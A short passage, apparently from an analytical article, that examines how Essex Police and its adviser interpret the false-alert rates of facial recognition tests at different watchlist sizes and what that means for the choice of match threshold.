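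Published test results are easy to misread. Essex Police says on its website that the chance of a false alert is "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure comes from NPL's test with 180,000 images, and the one in 57,000 figure comes from NPL's estimate for 1,800 images.

The same confusion may have affected the choice of threshold. The Cambridge study suggested going below 55 to reduce the demographic difference, but the police kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but wasn't necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alerts. That increase must refer to the list of 180,000, because with 18,000 images the total false alert rate was only about 0.05% even at a threshold of 50. With a list of 2,000, the increase shrinks to about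 0.0026%, which is one extra false alert for every 39,000 people scanned, or one every two or three typical Essex deployments.
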